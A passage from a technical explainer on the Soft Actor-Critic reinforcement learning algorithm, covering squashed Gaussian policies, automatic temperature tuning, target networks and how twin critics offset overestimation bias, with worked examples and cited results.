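2. The entropy term is −0.2 × (−1.2) = 0.24, which brings the next state's value to 9.64.
3. Discounting gives 0.99 × 9.64 ≈ 9.54.
4. Adding the reward gives y ≈ 10.54.

If the leg had fallen over and ended the episode, d would be 1 and the target would be just the reward, 1. A missing end flag is one of the first things Bista recommends checking for when the critics' values explode.

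The target depends on which a′ the actor sampled. A more typical action with log π = 0.5 and the same two estimates would have given a target of 10.21. A single sample is noisy but unbiased, and the noise averages out over many batches.

Both critics then move towards the same y. If they currently value the stored state and action at 10.2 and 9.9, their squared errors are about 0.12 and 0.41, so the second critic gets a larger correction. In the code Bista gives, the critics also train on the same batch, so any difference between them comes from their different random starting weights.

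The gradient step treats the target y as a fixed number. Otherwise, the optimiser could reduce the error by moving the target towards the critic's estimate instead of correcting the estimate. Bista's code therefore blocks gradients through the target. It also keeps the actor's update from changing the critics, since the easiest way to reduce the actor's loss would be to inflate the critics' values.

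### The squashed Gaussian

A motor has limits, while a Gaussian distribution has none. SAC's actor therefore produces its torque in two stages. The network outputs a mean μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s), and the algorithm draws a number u from that Gaussian. It then applies the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1:

a = tanh(u)

A final multiplication converts a to physical units. If the motor can apply up to 5 newton-metres in either direction, a = 0.6 means a torque of 3 newton-metres.

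The standard deviation depends on the state, so the policy can act precisely when the leg is about to topple and more randomly when it is stable. OpenAI's developers report that SAC did not work when they used one standard deviation for all states.

#### The reparameterisation trick

Updating the actor requires calculating how a small change in its weights would alter the value of its actions. Random sampling seems to make this hard to calculate, because a draw from a distribution has no obvious derivative with respect to the distribution's mean.

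The **reparameterisation trick** moves the randomness outside the network. The algorithm first draws ε from a standard Gaussian, which does not depend on any weights, and then computes

a = tanh( μ(s) + σ(s) ε )

Once ε is fixed, a is a smooth function of μ and σ. If μ = 0.4, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.6, then u = 0.7, a is about 0.604 and the torque is about 3.0 newton-metres. Raising μ by 0.01 raises a by about 0.0063. If the critic's estimate increases by 2 for each unit of a, this change in μ raises the estimate by about 0.013.

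#### The correction for tanh

The log π in SAC's losses has to refer to the action after squashing. Near u = 0.7, tanh shrinks an interval of width 0.01 to one of width 0.0063. The same probability now lies in a narrower interval, so its density is about 1.58 times as high. Haarnoja and colleagues account for this with the change-of-variables formula:

log π(a|s) = log N(u; μ, σ) − Σᵢ log( 1 − tanh²(uᵢ) )

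N is the Gaussian density, and the sum runs over the action's dimensions, one per motor. For the leg, the Gaussian part is −0.41 and the correction adds 0.45, so log π is about 0.05.

Leaving out the correction causes little harm when σ is small and a great deal when it is large. For a single motor with μ = 0, the entropies are:

| σ | Entropy without the correction | True entropy of the squashed action |
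|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.88 | −0.89 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 3.03 | −3.69 |

No distribution on the range from −1 to 1 can have an entropy above 0.69, so the uncorrected values in the lower two rows are impossible. At σ = 5, about 60% of the actions lie beyond ±0.99, so the motor mostly jumps between full torque in opposite directions. The uncorrected formula still assigns this policy a high entropy, which rewards the actor for increasing σ further. Automatic tuning would also lower α because of the uncorrected entropy of 3.03, although the true entropy of −3.69 requires a higher α.

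Bista lists this omission among the most common bugs in SAC implementations and warns that it may make the robot learn badly without crashing the training run.

The correct formula can still fail numerically. At u = 10, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds tanh(u) to exactly 1, so the correction becomes the logarithm of zero. Bista's code adds 0.000001 inside the logarithm and keeps log σ between −20 and 2, which limits σ to about 7.4. *FastDSAC* (2026), a variant for simulated humanoids, drops the tanh and computes log π directly from the Gaussian, partly to avoid these problems.

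Tanh also changes the shape of the distribution. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, tanh(μ) is 0.76, but the density of the squashed action peaks at about 0.90. This mismatch exists even when an implementation computes log π correctly. It matters during testing, when SAC usually takes the action tanh(μ) instead of sampling. *Spinning Up* notes that this tends to improve performance. *Rethinking Soft Actor-Critic in High-Dimensional Action Spaces* (2024) argues that ignoring the distortion affects which actions the policy selects, and reports better performance on simulated humanoid tasks with many motors after correcting for it.

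### Updating the actor

The actor's loss for a state s from the batch is

α log π(ã|s) − min( Q₁(s, ã), Q₂(s, ã) )

Here ã is a new action sampled from the current actor. The loss does not use the torque that the leg applied when it visited this state. Averaged over actions, the loss equals α times the actor's KL divergence from the Boltzmann policy, plus a constant, so reducing it moves the actor towards the policy that soft policy iteration would choose.

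SAC trains its actor on the minimum of the two current critics and computes the critics' target from the minimum of their two slowly moving copies. TD3 takes the minimum only in the target and trains its actor on the first critic alone.

Taking the minimum also determines which critic's slope the actor follows. Suppose that at ã = 0.604 the critics estimate 10.6 and 10.3. With α = 0.2, the loss is 0.2 × 0.05 − 10.3 = −10.29, and only the second critic affects the gradient. If the second critic's value falls as torque increases, the actor reduces the torque, even if the first critic's value rises steeply there. The first critic may be lower for another state or sample.

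Now suppose the lower critic's slope is 2 per unit of a, as in the earlier example. The gradient of the loss with respect to μ has two parts:

- The value part is −2 × 0.635 = −1.27, where 0.635 is the slope of tanh at u = 0.7. It pushes μ up, towards more torque.
- The entropy part is 0.2 × 2 × 0.604 = 0.24, which comes from the tanh correction. It pushes μ back towards the middle of the range, where tanh compresses actions less.

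The total is −1.03, so gradient descent raises μ. The entropy part would hold μ back more strongly at a higher temperature.

The Gaussian's own entropy always pushes σ towards a wider distribution. The effect of the critic's value on σ depends on the sample. Here ε = 0.6 produced more torque than the mean, and the critic gives more torque a higher value, so this sample favours a larger σ. With the same slope, ε = −0.6 would favour a smaller one. These effects cancel over many samples where the critic's value changes at a constant rate in u. Where the value has a sharp peak, moving away from it in either direction lowers the value, so σ shrinks.

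The entropy term matters more in this update than in the critics' target. In January 2018, Haarnoja and colleagues removed it from each place in turn. They found that it was crucial in the actor's loss, where it stopped the policy's spread from collapsing too early. It was less important in the value estimates and could even slow learning at the beginning. Consistent with this result, some later variants drop entropy from the critics and keep it in the actor.

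### Tuning the temperature

The right value of α changes during training because, as the policy improves, rewards get larger and the differences between good and bad actions grow. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore let the user choose a level of randomness, and the algorithm finds the α that produces it.

#### From a constraint to an update

They start from a constrained problem, which is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average entropy at or above H̄ at every time step:

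maximise E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ −log π(aₜ|sₜ) ] ≥ H̄ for every t

The constraint sets a minimum for the policy's entropy averaged over states, so the policy can be precise where one torque is clearly best and more random where several would do. It sets no maximum because maximising reward normally makes the policy more deterministic, which lowers its entropy to the minimum.

For the last time step, the problem becomes easier after adding the constraint to the objective with a price α ≥ 0:

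L(π, α) = E[ r ] + α( H(π) − H̄ )

Suppose an opponent chooses α to make L as small as possible. If the policy's entropy is below H̄, the bracket is negative, and the opponent can drive L to minus infinity by raising α. If the entropy is above H̄, the opponent's best choice is α = 0, which leaves only the reward. Maximising L over policies against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem.

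The expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities and the entropy is concave, so the order of the two choices does not matter. This property is strong duality. It allows the opponent to fix α first, after which the policy maximises E[r] + αH(π), SAC's usual objective. The temperature in that objective is thus the price of the entropy constraint. For the resulting policy, the best α minimises

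J(α) = E[ −α log π(a|s) − αH̄ ]

Its slope is H(π) − H̄, and gradient descent with learning rate λ gives

α ← α − λ( H(π) − H̄ )

The same argument applies to earlier time steps, working backwards from the end, with later entropies included in the soft Q-values. Each time step then has its own temperature. The practical algorithm uses a single α and takes one gradient step at a time instead of finding the best policy for each α. The convergence results for such shortcuts assume convexity, which neural networks do not satisfy, but Haarnoja and colleagues found that the method worked in practice.

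#### One rise and one fall

HalfCheetah has six motors and a usual target of H̄ = −6. Let α be 0.2 and λ be 0.0003.

If the policy has become too predictable and log π averages 7.5 over the batch, its entropy is −7.5, which is 1.5 below the target. The update raises α from 0.2 to 0.2 − 0.0003 × (−1.5) = 0.20045. The actor's next updates put slightly more weight on entropy, which widens the policy.

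If log π instead averages 4, the entropy is −4, which is 2 above the target, and the update lowers α to 0.2 − 0.0003 × 2 = 0.1994. The critics' values then carry more weight relative to entropy.

These steps use plain gradient descent, but two details change the numbers in real code. Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024), in *Decoupling regularization from the action space*, point out that the original SAC code adjusts log α instead of α, which keeps the temperature positive. The published optimiser, Adam, also rescales gradients, so a long run of similar gradients moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each update. If log α moves by 0.0003 per update, doubling the temperature takes about 2,300 updates. The tuning can therefore follow gradual changes in the policy but responds slowly to sudden ones.

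The same rule works for policies whose entropy is too hard to compute. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) applies it to policies that generate actions by gradually removing noise and replaces the entropy with a lower bound.

#### Why minus the number of action dimensions

The usual target entropy is H̄ = −dim(A), where dim(A) is the number of action dimensions, so each motor contributes −1. A uniform distribution has an entropy of −1 when its width is e⁻¹, or about 0.37, which is 18% of the range from −1 to 1. A Gaussian centred on zero has the same entropy when its standard deviation is about 0.09, or roughly 0.45 newton-metres for the leg's motor.

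The target scales with the number of motors because the entropies of independent motors add up. If a 17-motor robot had a total target of −1, each motor would have to act far more randomly than the leg's single motor.

The target of −1 per dimension is a rule of thumb. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning in Differentiable Multiphysics Simulation* (2024) uses −0.5 per dimension, equivalent to an even spread over 30% of the range. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses log 0.2, or −1.61, which corresponds to 10%. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* lowers the target during training, so the policy explores widely at first and becomes more precise later.

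A policy that meets a negative entropy target has negative entropy on average, so the entropy "bonus" is usually a penalty. On HalfCheetah at α = 0.2, it averages −1.2 per step, which lowers the critics' values by about 119 over a long run at γ = 0.99. This shift does not affect which actions are best if every state has the same penalty and episodes never end early. If an episode can end early, ending it avoids the later penalties. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning in Differentiable Multiphysics Simulation* shifts and rescales the entropy to lie roughly between 0 and 1, which removes most of this offset.

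Mohammadpour and colleagues object that the rule depends on the number of motors but not on their range. If an action can only vary between −0.005 and 0.005, its highest possible entropy is log 0.01, or about −4.6. A target of −1 is then unreachable, so the slope H(π) − H̄ stays negative whatever the policy does, and α grows without limit. In their tests on simulated robots with rescaled actions, the temperature became very high and learning failed.

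One proposal sets the target entropy a fixed fraction of the way from the lowest sensible entropy to the highest possible one. A fraction of about 0.77 reproduces the usual target of −1 for actions between −1 and 1, and the target remains reachable when the action range shrinks.

The objection applies to code that measures π in the motor's own units. Bista's code computes log π on the scale from −1 to 1 before converting the action to physical units, so changing the motor's range does not affect the entropy. Mohammadpour and colleagues' proposal is still useful when the set of available actions varies from state to state, because no single temperature or target suits every state.

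### Moving the target networks

After the gradient steps, each target network's weights move 0.5% of the way towards its critic's weights. Each target network is therefore a weighted average of all its critic's past versions, in which the newest counts for 0.5% and each older one for slightly less. The weighted average age of these versions is about 200 updates.

This filters out brief errors. If a bad batch shifts the critic's weights for ten updates before later batches correct them, the target network absorbs at most about 5% of the shift. If the shift lasts for 1,000 updates, the target network absorbs more than 99% of it. A larger τ would pass on both improvements and errors faster, and at τ = 1 the target network would equal the critic after every update.

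An alternative is to copy the weights all at once, but less often. In an August 2018 revision of the January paper, Haarnoja and colleagues tested a version that made a full copy every 1,000 updates. It performed about as well as the smoothed version except on the 21-joint Humanoid, where the smoothed version learned faster. The method in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* also makes full copies at fixed intervals.

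SAC's need for target networks is less clear than DDPG's was. The original January version could learn robustly without a target network. *DIME* (2025), another maximum-entropy method, omits target networks and instead normalises the signals inside the critic. But *DIME* also changes the critic and the policy in other ways, so its success does not show that standard SAC could safely drop target networks.

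### What changed during 2018

The name SAC covers several algorithms from the same year. The original January version had a single critic and a separate value network, V(s), that learned the soft value of a state. The critic's target was r + γV̄(s′), where V̄ was a slowly updated copy of the value network. The policy was a mixture of Gaussians, typically two or four, so it could favour two distinct torques at once.

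The reparameterisation trick does not work for such a mixture, because choosing one of the Gaussians is a discrete step. The actor instead learned from a likelihood-ratio estimator, which made sampled actions more or less probable depending on how their values compared with a baseline from the value network. When Haarnoja and colleagues switched to reparameterisation in a test, learning became somewhat faster and more stable, but the policy could no longer be a mixture.

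Another test in the same paper helps explain why later versions of SAC dropped the value network. The network was important as a baseline for the actor but had only a minor effect on the critic's targets. Once the actor used reparameterisation, it no longer needed the baseline.

The August revision used two critics and a single squashed Gaussian, but kept the value network. It also left α out of the formulas and scaled the rewards for each task instead. Its reward scales of 5 to 20 are equivalent to temperatures of 0.2 to 0.05.

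The December paper made two main changes:

- It dropped the value network. The critics' target now uses a freshly sampled next action and the target copies of the critics. Training updates three networks instead of four, although the total in memory stays at five because each critic now needs its own copy.
- It added automatic tuning of α. The user no longer has to search for a reward scale for every task, and the default target entropy follows from the number of motors.

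The version of SAC matters when comparing published results, because an experiment may use a fixed temperature α, a tuned one or the older value network, and these can behave differently when the rewards change in size. With a fixed α, larger rewards make the policy more deterministic, whereas automatic tuning adjusts α until the average entropy returns to its target.

### The published settings

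The December paper used the same settings for all its simulated benchmarks:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Optimiser | Adam |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 |
| Replay buffer size | 1,000,000 transitions |
| Batch size | 256 transitions |
| Hidden layers in each network | 2, with 256 units each |
| Activation function | ReLU (negative inputs become zero) |
| Target entropy H̄ | −dim(A) |
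| Smoothing constant τ | 0.005 |
| Target network update | after every gradient step |
| Gradient steps per environment step | 1 |

The last setting is the number of gradient steps per environment step, which controls how much the algorithm learns from each new piece of experience. In January, Haarnoja and colleagues had found that taking several worked best. They used four for their main comparison and 16 to test consistency across random seeds, but 16 made longer experiments too slow.

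Other implementations have different defaults. *Spinning Up* uses a learning rate of 0.001, a batch size of 100 and a fixed temperature α of 0.2. Its developers fixed α for simplicity, but they note that practitioners generally prefer the tuned version.

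## Why there are two critics

A critic's estimates are never exact. Training pushes the actor towards actions with high estimates, including some that only look good because the critic has overrated them. Researchers call this **overestimation bias**, and SAC trains a second critic to counter it.

### How random errors turn into a positive bias

The effect is easiest to see with a fixed list of actions. Suppose the robot leg can choose among ten torques in the next state, all with a true value of 10. The critic's estimates have independent random errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ (here the spread of the errors, not of the policy). Q-learning, the method behind DQN, builds its target from the highest of the ten estimates, which usually has a large positive error. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by about 1.54σ on average. At σ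 = 1, the target therefore contains 11.54 on average instead of 10. The average excess would be 0.56σ with two torques and 1.16σ with five.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first analysis of this effect. They assumed errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, and showed that the maximum over n equally good actions is too high by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, or 0.82ε for ten actions. Equally good actions are the worst case. If one action is so much better that its range of error doesn't overlap with the others, the maximum always picks that action and the bias disappears. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected a large bias in navigation, where several movements lead to places of about equal merit, and a small one in games with few good moves. Motor control looks more like navigation, since a torque of 3.0 newton-metres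 is usually about as good as one of 3.1. However, a smooth critic makes similar errors for nearby torques, so a continuous range of torques doesn't act like an infinite list of actions with independent errors.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, showed that estimation errors can make the maximum too high even when they are not independent or random. Suppose all actions in a state have the same true value, and the estimates average to that value but are not all correct. At least one estimate must then be too high, so the maximum is too high. If there are m actions and the mean squared error is C, the maximum is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), which is a third for C = 1 and ten actions.

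They illustrated this by fitting polynomials to exact values at a few sampled states, with a separate fit for each of ten actions. The highest of the ten curves lay above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial passed through every sample but made larger errors between samples and overestimated more, so a bigger network would not necessarily reduce the overestimation.

Noisy rewards make the bias worse. *ADDQ* (2025) proves a lower bound on Q-learning's overestimation in a simple task with normally distributed rewards. The bound grows with the reward variance and the number of actions, and it holds for any rule that explores enough.

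### How the bias spreads

Bootstrapping passes the overestimate, discounted by γ, back to earlier states, where taking the maximum adds more. If every maximum adds 1.54σ, the bias b settles where b = γ(b + 1.54σ), which is about 14σ at γ = 0.9 and 152σ at γ = 0.99. These figures are an extreme case because they assume ten equally good actions in every state and errors that never shrink.

Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010) gives a more concrete example, roulette. The learner can place any of 170 bets of $1 or walk away. Nearly all the bets lose about 5 cents on average, so walking away, worth $0, is the best choice. After a bet the learner returns to the same table, so the value of one bet includes the estimated value of the next. After 100,000 updates of every action at γ = 0.95, Q-learning valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67.

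The random payouts caused the errors, and bootstrapping made them persist. Q-learning in this run used a learning rate of 1/n at the nth update. At that rate, an error shared by all the bets shrinks only in proportion to n^−0.05, so 56% of it remains after 100,000 updates. A learning rate that fell more slowly brought the estimates down to about $9.60, which still strongly favored continuing to gamble.

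Overestimation can make the policy worse because the errors differ between states and actions. If every value were too high by the same amount, the ranking of the actions would not change. Thrun and Schwartz considered a path to a goal that pays a reward of 1. The true values grow by a factor of 1/γ with each step towards the goal, or about 1% at γ = 0.99, so a small overestimate can make a step backwards look better than a step forwards. By their analysis, a learner with five actions and a path of 60 steps should fail if its errors exceed about 0.009. In their simulated robot task, learning failed completely at γ = 0.98 and above, even with the best function approximator they tried. Later methods do learn at γ = 0.99, so this was not a general limit.

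Van Hasselt and colleagues found overestimation in all 49 Atari games on which they tested DQN, though to very different degrees. On Pong, DQN's value estimates were slightly too high, but it still played optimally. On Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell as the estimates grew to extreme levels.

Optimism can help in reinforcement learning, because a learner that overrates unfamiliar actions will try them and find out what they do. But that optimism should fade with experience. The roulette learner had updated its estimate for every bet 100,000 times and still overrated all of them.

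### The same bias with a gradient-trained actor

SAC and DDPG never compute a maximum over actions. The actor only takes small steps in the direction that raises the critic's estimate, so it's less obvious that the same bias should appear. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, the TD3 paper, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger argue that it does.

They start from a deterministic actor and compare two possible updates of the same size. One follows the slope of the critic's estimate, as DDPG does. The other follows the slope of the true value, which no algorithm knows. Call the resulting policies the critic's choice and the true choice. The argument then has three steps, with all values averaged over states:

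1. For a small enough step, the critic rates its own choice at least as highly as the true choice, because following its slope is the fastest way to raise its estimate.
2. For a small enough step, the true value of the true choice is at least as high as the true value of the critic's choice, for the same reason.
3. Suppose the critic does not underestimate the true choice. Then its estimate for its own choice is at least its estimate for the true choice, which is at least the true choice's real value, which is at least the real value of the critic's choice.

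The critic therefore overestimates the policy that the actor has just adopted, or at best gets it right.

The proof assumes small steps and gradients rescaled to the same length. Without the rescaling, it needs a stronger condition, that the critic is correct on average for every policy from the current one some distance towards the true choice. In either case, the proof depends heavily on the assumption in step 3. A critic that already underestimates the true choice by a wide margin need not overestimate its own choice, so the proof shows only the direction in which an initially fair critic drifts, not how far it drifts or where it must end up. Fujimoto and colleagues accept that a single update may add very little overestimation, but they worry about many updates in a row. A poor action gets a high estimate, the actor moves towards it, and the next targets include that estimate.

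SAC's actor is random and its objective includes entropy, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) analyses overestimation in this soft setting and relates its size to the variance of the critic's errors. The bias arises because the best soft value is α log Z, where Z sums exp(Q/α) over the actions. This is a convex function of the Q estimates, so a positive error raises it by more than an equal negative error lowers it.

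For normal errors, the average increase is at most σ²/(2α). With σ = α = 1, this bound is 0.5, compared with an increase of 1.54 for an ordinary maximum over ten equal actions. As α goes to zero, the increase approaches that of the ordinary maximum. Entropy reduces overestimation at high temperatures but doesn't remove it. These figures assume a Boltzmann policy that adapts immediately to every error, whereas SAC's Gaussian actor follows the critic more slowly.

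#### Measuring it in DDPG

To see whether the bias occurs in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG for a million steps on Hopper and Walker2d. During training, they averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states. They also started 1,000 episodes from states in the replay buffer, ran the current policy and averaged the discounted returns. DDPG's estimates were clearly higher than the returns on both tasks. The gap was much smaller when they used two critics and took the lower of the two estimates.

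A second experiment on Hopper points to the actor as the cause. It compared critics whose target networks followed them at different speeds, including one that copied the critic after every update. With a fixed policy, the fastest copying made the estimates more volatile, but all the versions settled at similar values. When the policy kept learning from the critic, fast copying made the estimates diverge because the actor exploited the critic's noise.

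### From Double Q-learning to the minimum

The maximum is biased because the same errors decide which action to select and what value to give it. Van Hasselt's remedy in 2010 was to separate the two jobs. **Double Q-learning** keeps two tables of values and uses each transition to update only one of them, chosen at random. To update table A, the algorithm finds the best next action according to A but takes its value from B:

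y = r + γQ_B(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q_A(s′, a)

The action may have the highest value in table A because table A happens to overestimate it. Table B learned from different transitions, so its error for that action is as likely to be negative as positive.

Using B's estimate for the action A picks removes the upward bias but can introduce a downward one. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another is worth 0, and A picks the better one 80% of the time. B's estimate for A's choice then averages 0.8, while the correct maximum is 1. The estimate is unbiased only if A always picks a best action, or if all the actions are equally good. In roulette, where almost all the bets are alike, Double Q-learning converged much faster than Q-learning and showed no significant underestimation.

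In a second test, on a small grid with very noisy rewards, Double Q-learning's value estimates for the starting state were about as wrong as Q-learning's, but its policies were clearly better. The average size of the errors matters less than whether they lead the agent to choose the wrong actions.

#### Double DQN

Van Hasselt and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in 2015 without training a second network. In **Double DQN**, the main network selects the next action, and DQN's existing target network, a periodic copy of the main one, estimates that action's value. With all other settings unchanged, this raised the median score over 49 Atari games from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester. The score on Asterix, one of the games where DQN's estimates had exploded, rose from about 6,000 to 15,150. This makes it much more likely that overestimation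 had caused the low scores.

The two networks in Double DQN are not independent, however, because one is an older copy of the other. Just after each copy they are identical, so the method reverts to ordinary Q-learning. Partly for this reason, van Hasselt and colleagues copied the network a third as often in a tuned version.

Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimated values in all 57 Atari games except Montezuma's Revenge. They then trained two sets of values on different batches, with each providing targets for the other, as in the 2010 algorithm. This reduced overestimation in 42 of the games and raised a robust average of the scores by 31%, although the two sets still shared most of one network.

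Separate networks lowered the estimates further, often into underestimation, but the gain over Double DQN shrank to 23%. Giving each network its own replay buffer reduced the bias again but substantially harmed performance. Making the two estimates more independent therefore reliably lowers overestimation but may not improve the policy.

#### Why the same trick fails with an actor

The actor-critic equivalent of Double DQN uses the current actor to choose the next action and the target critic to evaluate it. Fujimoto and colleagues tried this and found about as much overestimation as in DDPG. An Atari learner can switch its preferred action abruptly when one action's estimated value overtakes another's, but an actor changes only slightly with each update. In SAC, the target critic lags by only about 200 updates on average, and the errors that influenced the actor hardly change in that time.

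SAC's own target already has this form. With only one critic, SAC would have just this weak protection, plus whatever its entropy term provides.

The next attempt was a full version of Double Q-learning, with two actors and two critics. Each actor learns from its own critic. To compute a critic's target, its actor selects the action and the other critic evaluates it. This reduced the bias more than Double DQN did but did not eliminate it. The critics learn from the same replay buffer and appear in each other's targets, so they share many errors. In some states, the second critic gives the first actor's action a higher value than the first critic does. The first critic's value is probably already too high, because its actor selected that action, and using the second critic's value then increases the overestimation.

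Fujimoto and colleagues therefore used the first critic's estimate as a ceiling on the second's, so the target uses the smaller of the two. This method is called **clipped double Q-learning**. Suppose the true value of the next action is 9.5 and the first critic estimates 10.0. If the second critic estimates 9.4, both Double Q-learning and the clipped version use 9.4. If it estimates 10.6, Double Q-learning uses 10.6 and the clipped version uses 10.0. With the same estimates, the clipped target can never exceed the target from the first critic alone.

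To save computation, TD3 keeps only one actor and trains both critics towards the same target. SAC took over this arrangement.

#### What is left of the original idea

Nagarajan and colleagues point out that SAC's twin critics differ greatly from Double Q-learning. The two critics share one target, evaluate the same action from the same policy and train on the same batches. Double Q-learning relied on different data to keep the estimates in its two tables different.

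SAC's two critics differ only because they start from different random weights. If they started from the same weights, they would receive identical updates, and taking the minimum of their estimates would have no effect. Nagarajan and colleagues could start their two sets of values from the same weights because training on different batches soon made them differ.

The shared target also pulls the critics together. If each critic is a table with one entry for every state and action, each update moves the same entry in both tables towards the same target, so the difference between them shrinks. At a learning rate of 0.1, a difference of 1 falls to about 0.35 after ten updates of that entry. Once the tables agree, taking the minimum changes nothing and the method is ordinary Q-learning. The TD3 paper uses this to prove that clipped double Q-learning with such tables converges to the optimal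 values in a finite task, provided that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rates shrink suitably.

Updating a neural network for one state also changes its estimates for others, so the two critics may not agree everywhere. They are most likely to agree on states and actions that are common in the buffer, where they have fitted the same targets many times. On rare ones, each critic extrapolates from its own weights.

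### Why a low estimate seems safer than a high one

Taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates replaces a risk of overestimation with a risk of underestimation. Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimation because the actor tends to avoid underrated actions, so those errors spread less. Suppose two torques are both worth 10. If the critic rates one at 12, the actor moves towards it, the torque appears in later targets, and the excess of 2 spreads to the estimates for earlier states. If the critic instead rates one at 8, the actor avoids it and the low value rarely enters a target. The leg performs just as well with the other torque.

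The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same comparison. Underestimation may slow policy improvement, while overestimation can draw the actor towards high values that don't exist.

One reason for caution about this argument is that experience corrects overestimates and underestimates differently. When the actor favours an overrated torque, the leg tries it, and the worse-than-predicted results enter the buffer. Van Hasselt noted that such exploration can reduce overestimation in Q-learning. An underrated torque gets fewer trials, so its estimate may stay too low for longer, which harms the policy if that torque was the best one.

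Taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates also lowers the values of actions the actor chooses, not just those it avoids. The target uses the actor's own next action, so an underestimate of that action's value spreads to earlier states. The case for the minimum is therefore strongest where it only cancels an existing overestimate.

### How much the minimum lowers the estimate

The size of the correction depends on how closely the critics' errors agree. Let the true value be q, and let the two estimates be q + e₁ and q + e₂. Both errors are normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, and their correlation is ρ. For any two numbers, the smaller one equals their average minus half the distance between them:

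min(e₁, e₂) = (e₁ + e₂)/2 − |e₁ − e₂|/2

The average of the two errors has a mean of zero, so the whole effect comes from the second term. The difference e₁ − e₂ is normal with a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ). The mean absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation s is s√(2/π), so the mean of |e₁ − e₂| is 2σ√((1 − ρ)/π). Halving it gives

E[ min(q + e₁, q + e₂) ] = q − σ√((1 − ρ)/π)

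*Exact Distribution of the Max/Min of Two Gaussian Random Variables* (Nadarajah and Kotz, 2008) gives the general formula for unequal means and variances, which reduces to this one when the two estimates have the same mean and variance.

| Correlation ρ | Average shift from taking the minimum |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.56σ |
| 0.5 | −0.40σ |
| 0.9 | −0.18σ |
| 0.99 | −0.06σ |
| 1 | 0 |

If the critics make the same errors, a second critic adds nothing, however large those errors are. Taking the minimum also lowers uncertain estimates more than reliable ones, because the shift in the formula grows with σ. Fujimoto and colleagues consider this a second benefit because it steers the policy towards states whose values the critics estimate reliably. But the correction only accounts for uncertainty that makes the critics' estimates differ.

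For any pair of estimates, the correction is half the **critic disagreement**, the absolute difference between them. Estimates of 10.0 and 9.4 have an average of 9.7 and a disagreement of 0.6, so the minimum is 0.3 below the average.

The formula describes an action chosen without regard to the errors, but SAC's actor favors actions for which the smaller estimate is high. If the algorithm picked whichever of the ten equally good torques had the highest estimate, the median excess over the true value would be about 1.50σ with one critic. Using the minimum of two independent critics would reduce it to about 0.65σ, but with a correlation of 0.9 it would fall only to about 1.3σ. The minimum therefore doesn't guarantee an underestimate. Whether the estimate is too high or too low depends on how strongly the actor exploits errors and how many of them the critics share.

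### What the second critic contributes in practice

TD3 differs from DDPG in two other ways besides the minimum. It updates the actor only once for every two critic updates, and it adds a little noise to the next action in the target so that the critic cannot rely on a narrow peak. (SAC gets a similar effect from its random policy.) Fujimoto and colleagues removed or replaced individual parts and trained each version ten times for a million steps. These are the average returns at the end of training:

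| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without clipped double Q-learning | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Double Q-learning instead | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Double DQN instead | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |

Removing clipped double Q-learning cut the return by 80% on Ant and by about 44% on Hopper and Walker2d. In TD3's main results, the standard deviation between runs was about 1,000 on Ant and 115 on Hopper, so the losses of 3,335 on Ant and 1,468 on Hopper are unlikely to be due to chance. On HalfCheetah the return rose by 260, which is well within the variation between runs. On Ant, the ranking of the versions also matches the bias measurements, with Double DQN helping a little, Double Q-learning helping more and taking the minimum of the two critics helping most.

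Adding only the minimum to a retuned DDPG had less consistent effects. It raised the return on Ant from 564 to 3,819 and on Walker2d from 2,362 to 3,979. On Hopper the return barely changed, from 1,062 to 1,134, so the large loss there in the first comparison reflects how the minimum works together with TD3's other changes. On HalfCheetah, where overestimation evidently did little damage, correcting for it lowered the return from 8,401 to 6,470.

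All these versions had deterministic actors. For SAC, Haarnoja and colleagues reported that a single critic was enough to learn difficult tasks, including the 21-joint Humanoid. They found that two critics made training significantly faster, especially on the harder tasks, but gave no figures for the comparison. They also found that using two critics in soft Q-learning improved its performance in most environments.

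On Ant, SAC thus seems to depend less on the second critic than TD3 does. A plausible reason is the softened maximum, which forces the actor to stay random. The actor then can't concentrate on one narrow peak in the critic's estimates, so it gains less from any single error. This protection weakens as the temperature falls.

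## What taking the minimum costs

Taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates puts the target below their average by half the difference between them, whether or not the critics overestimated the value. If this correction is larger than the overestimation, the target is too low. This **underestimation bias** is the main drawback of clipped double Q-learning, apart from the extra computation.

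### How targets become too low

Saglam, Duran and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods*, worked out when this happens. Suppose both critics overestimate an action by ε on average, and their errors vary around that average with a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ. The expected error of the minimum is then

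ε − σ√((1 − ρ)/π)

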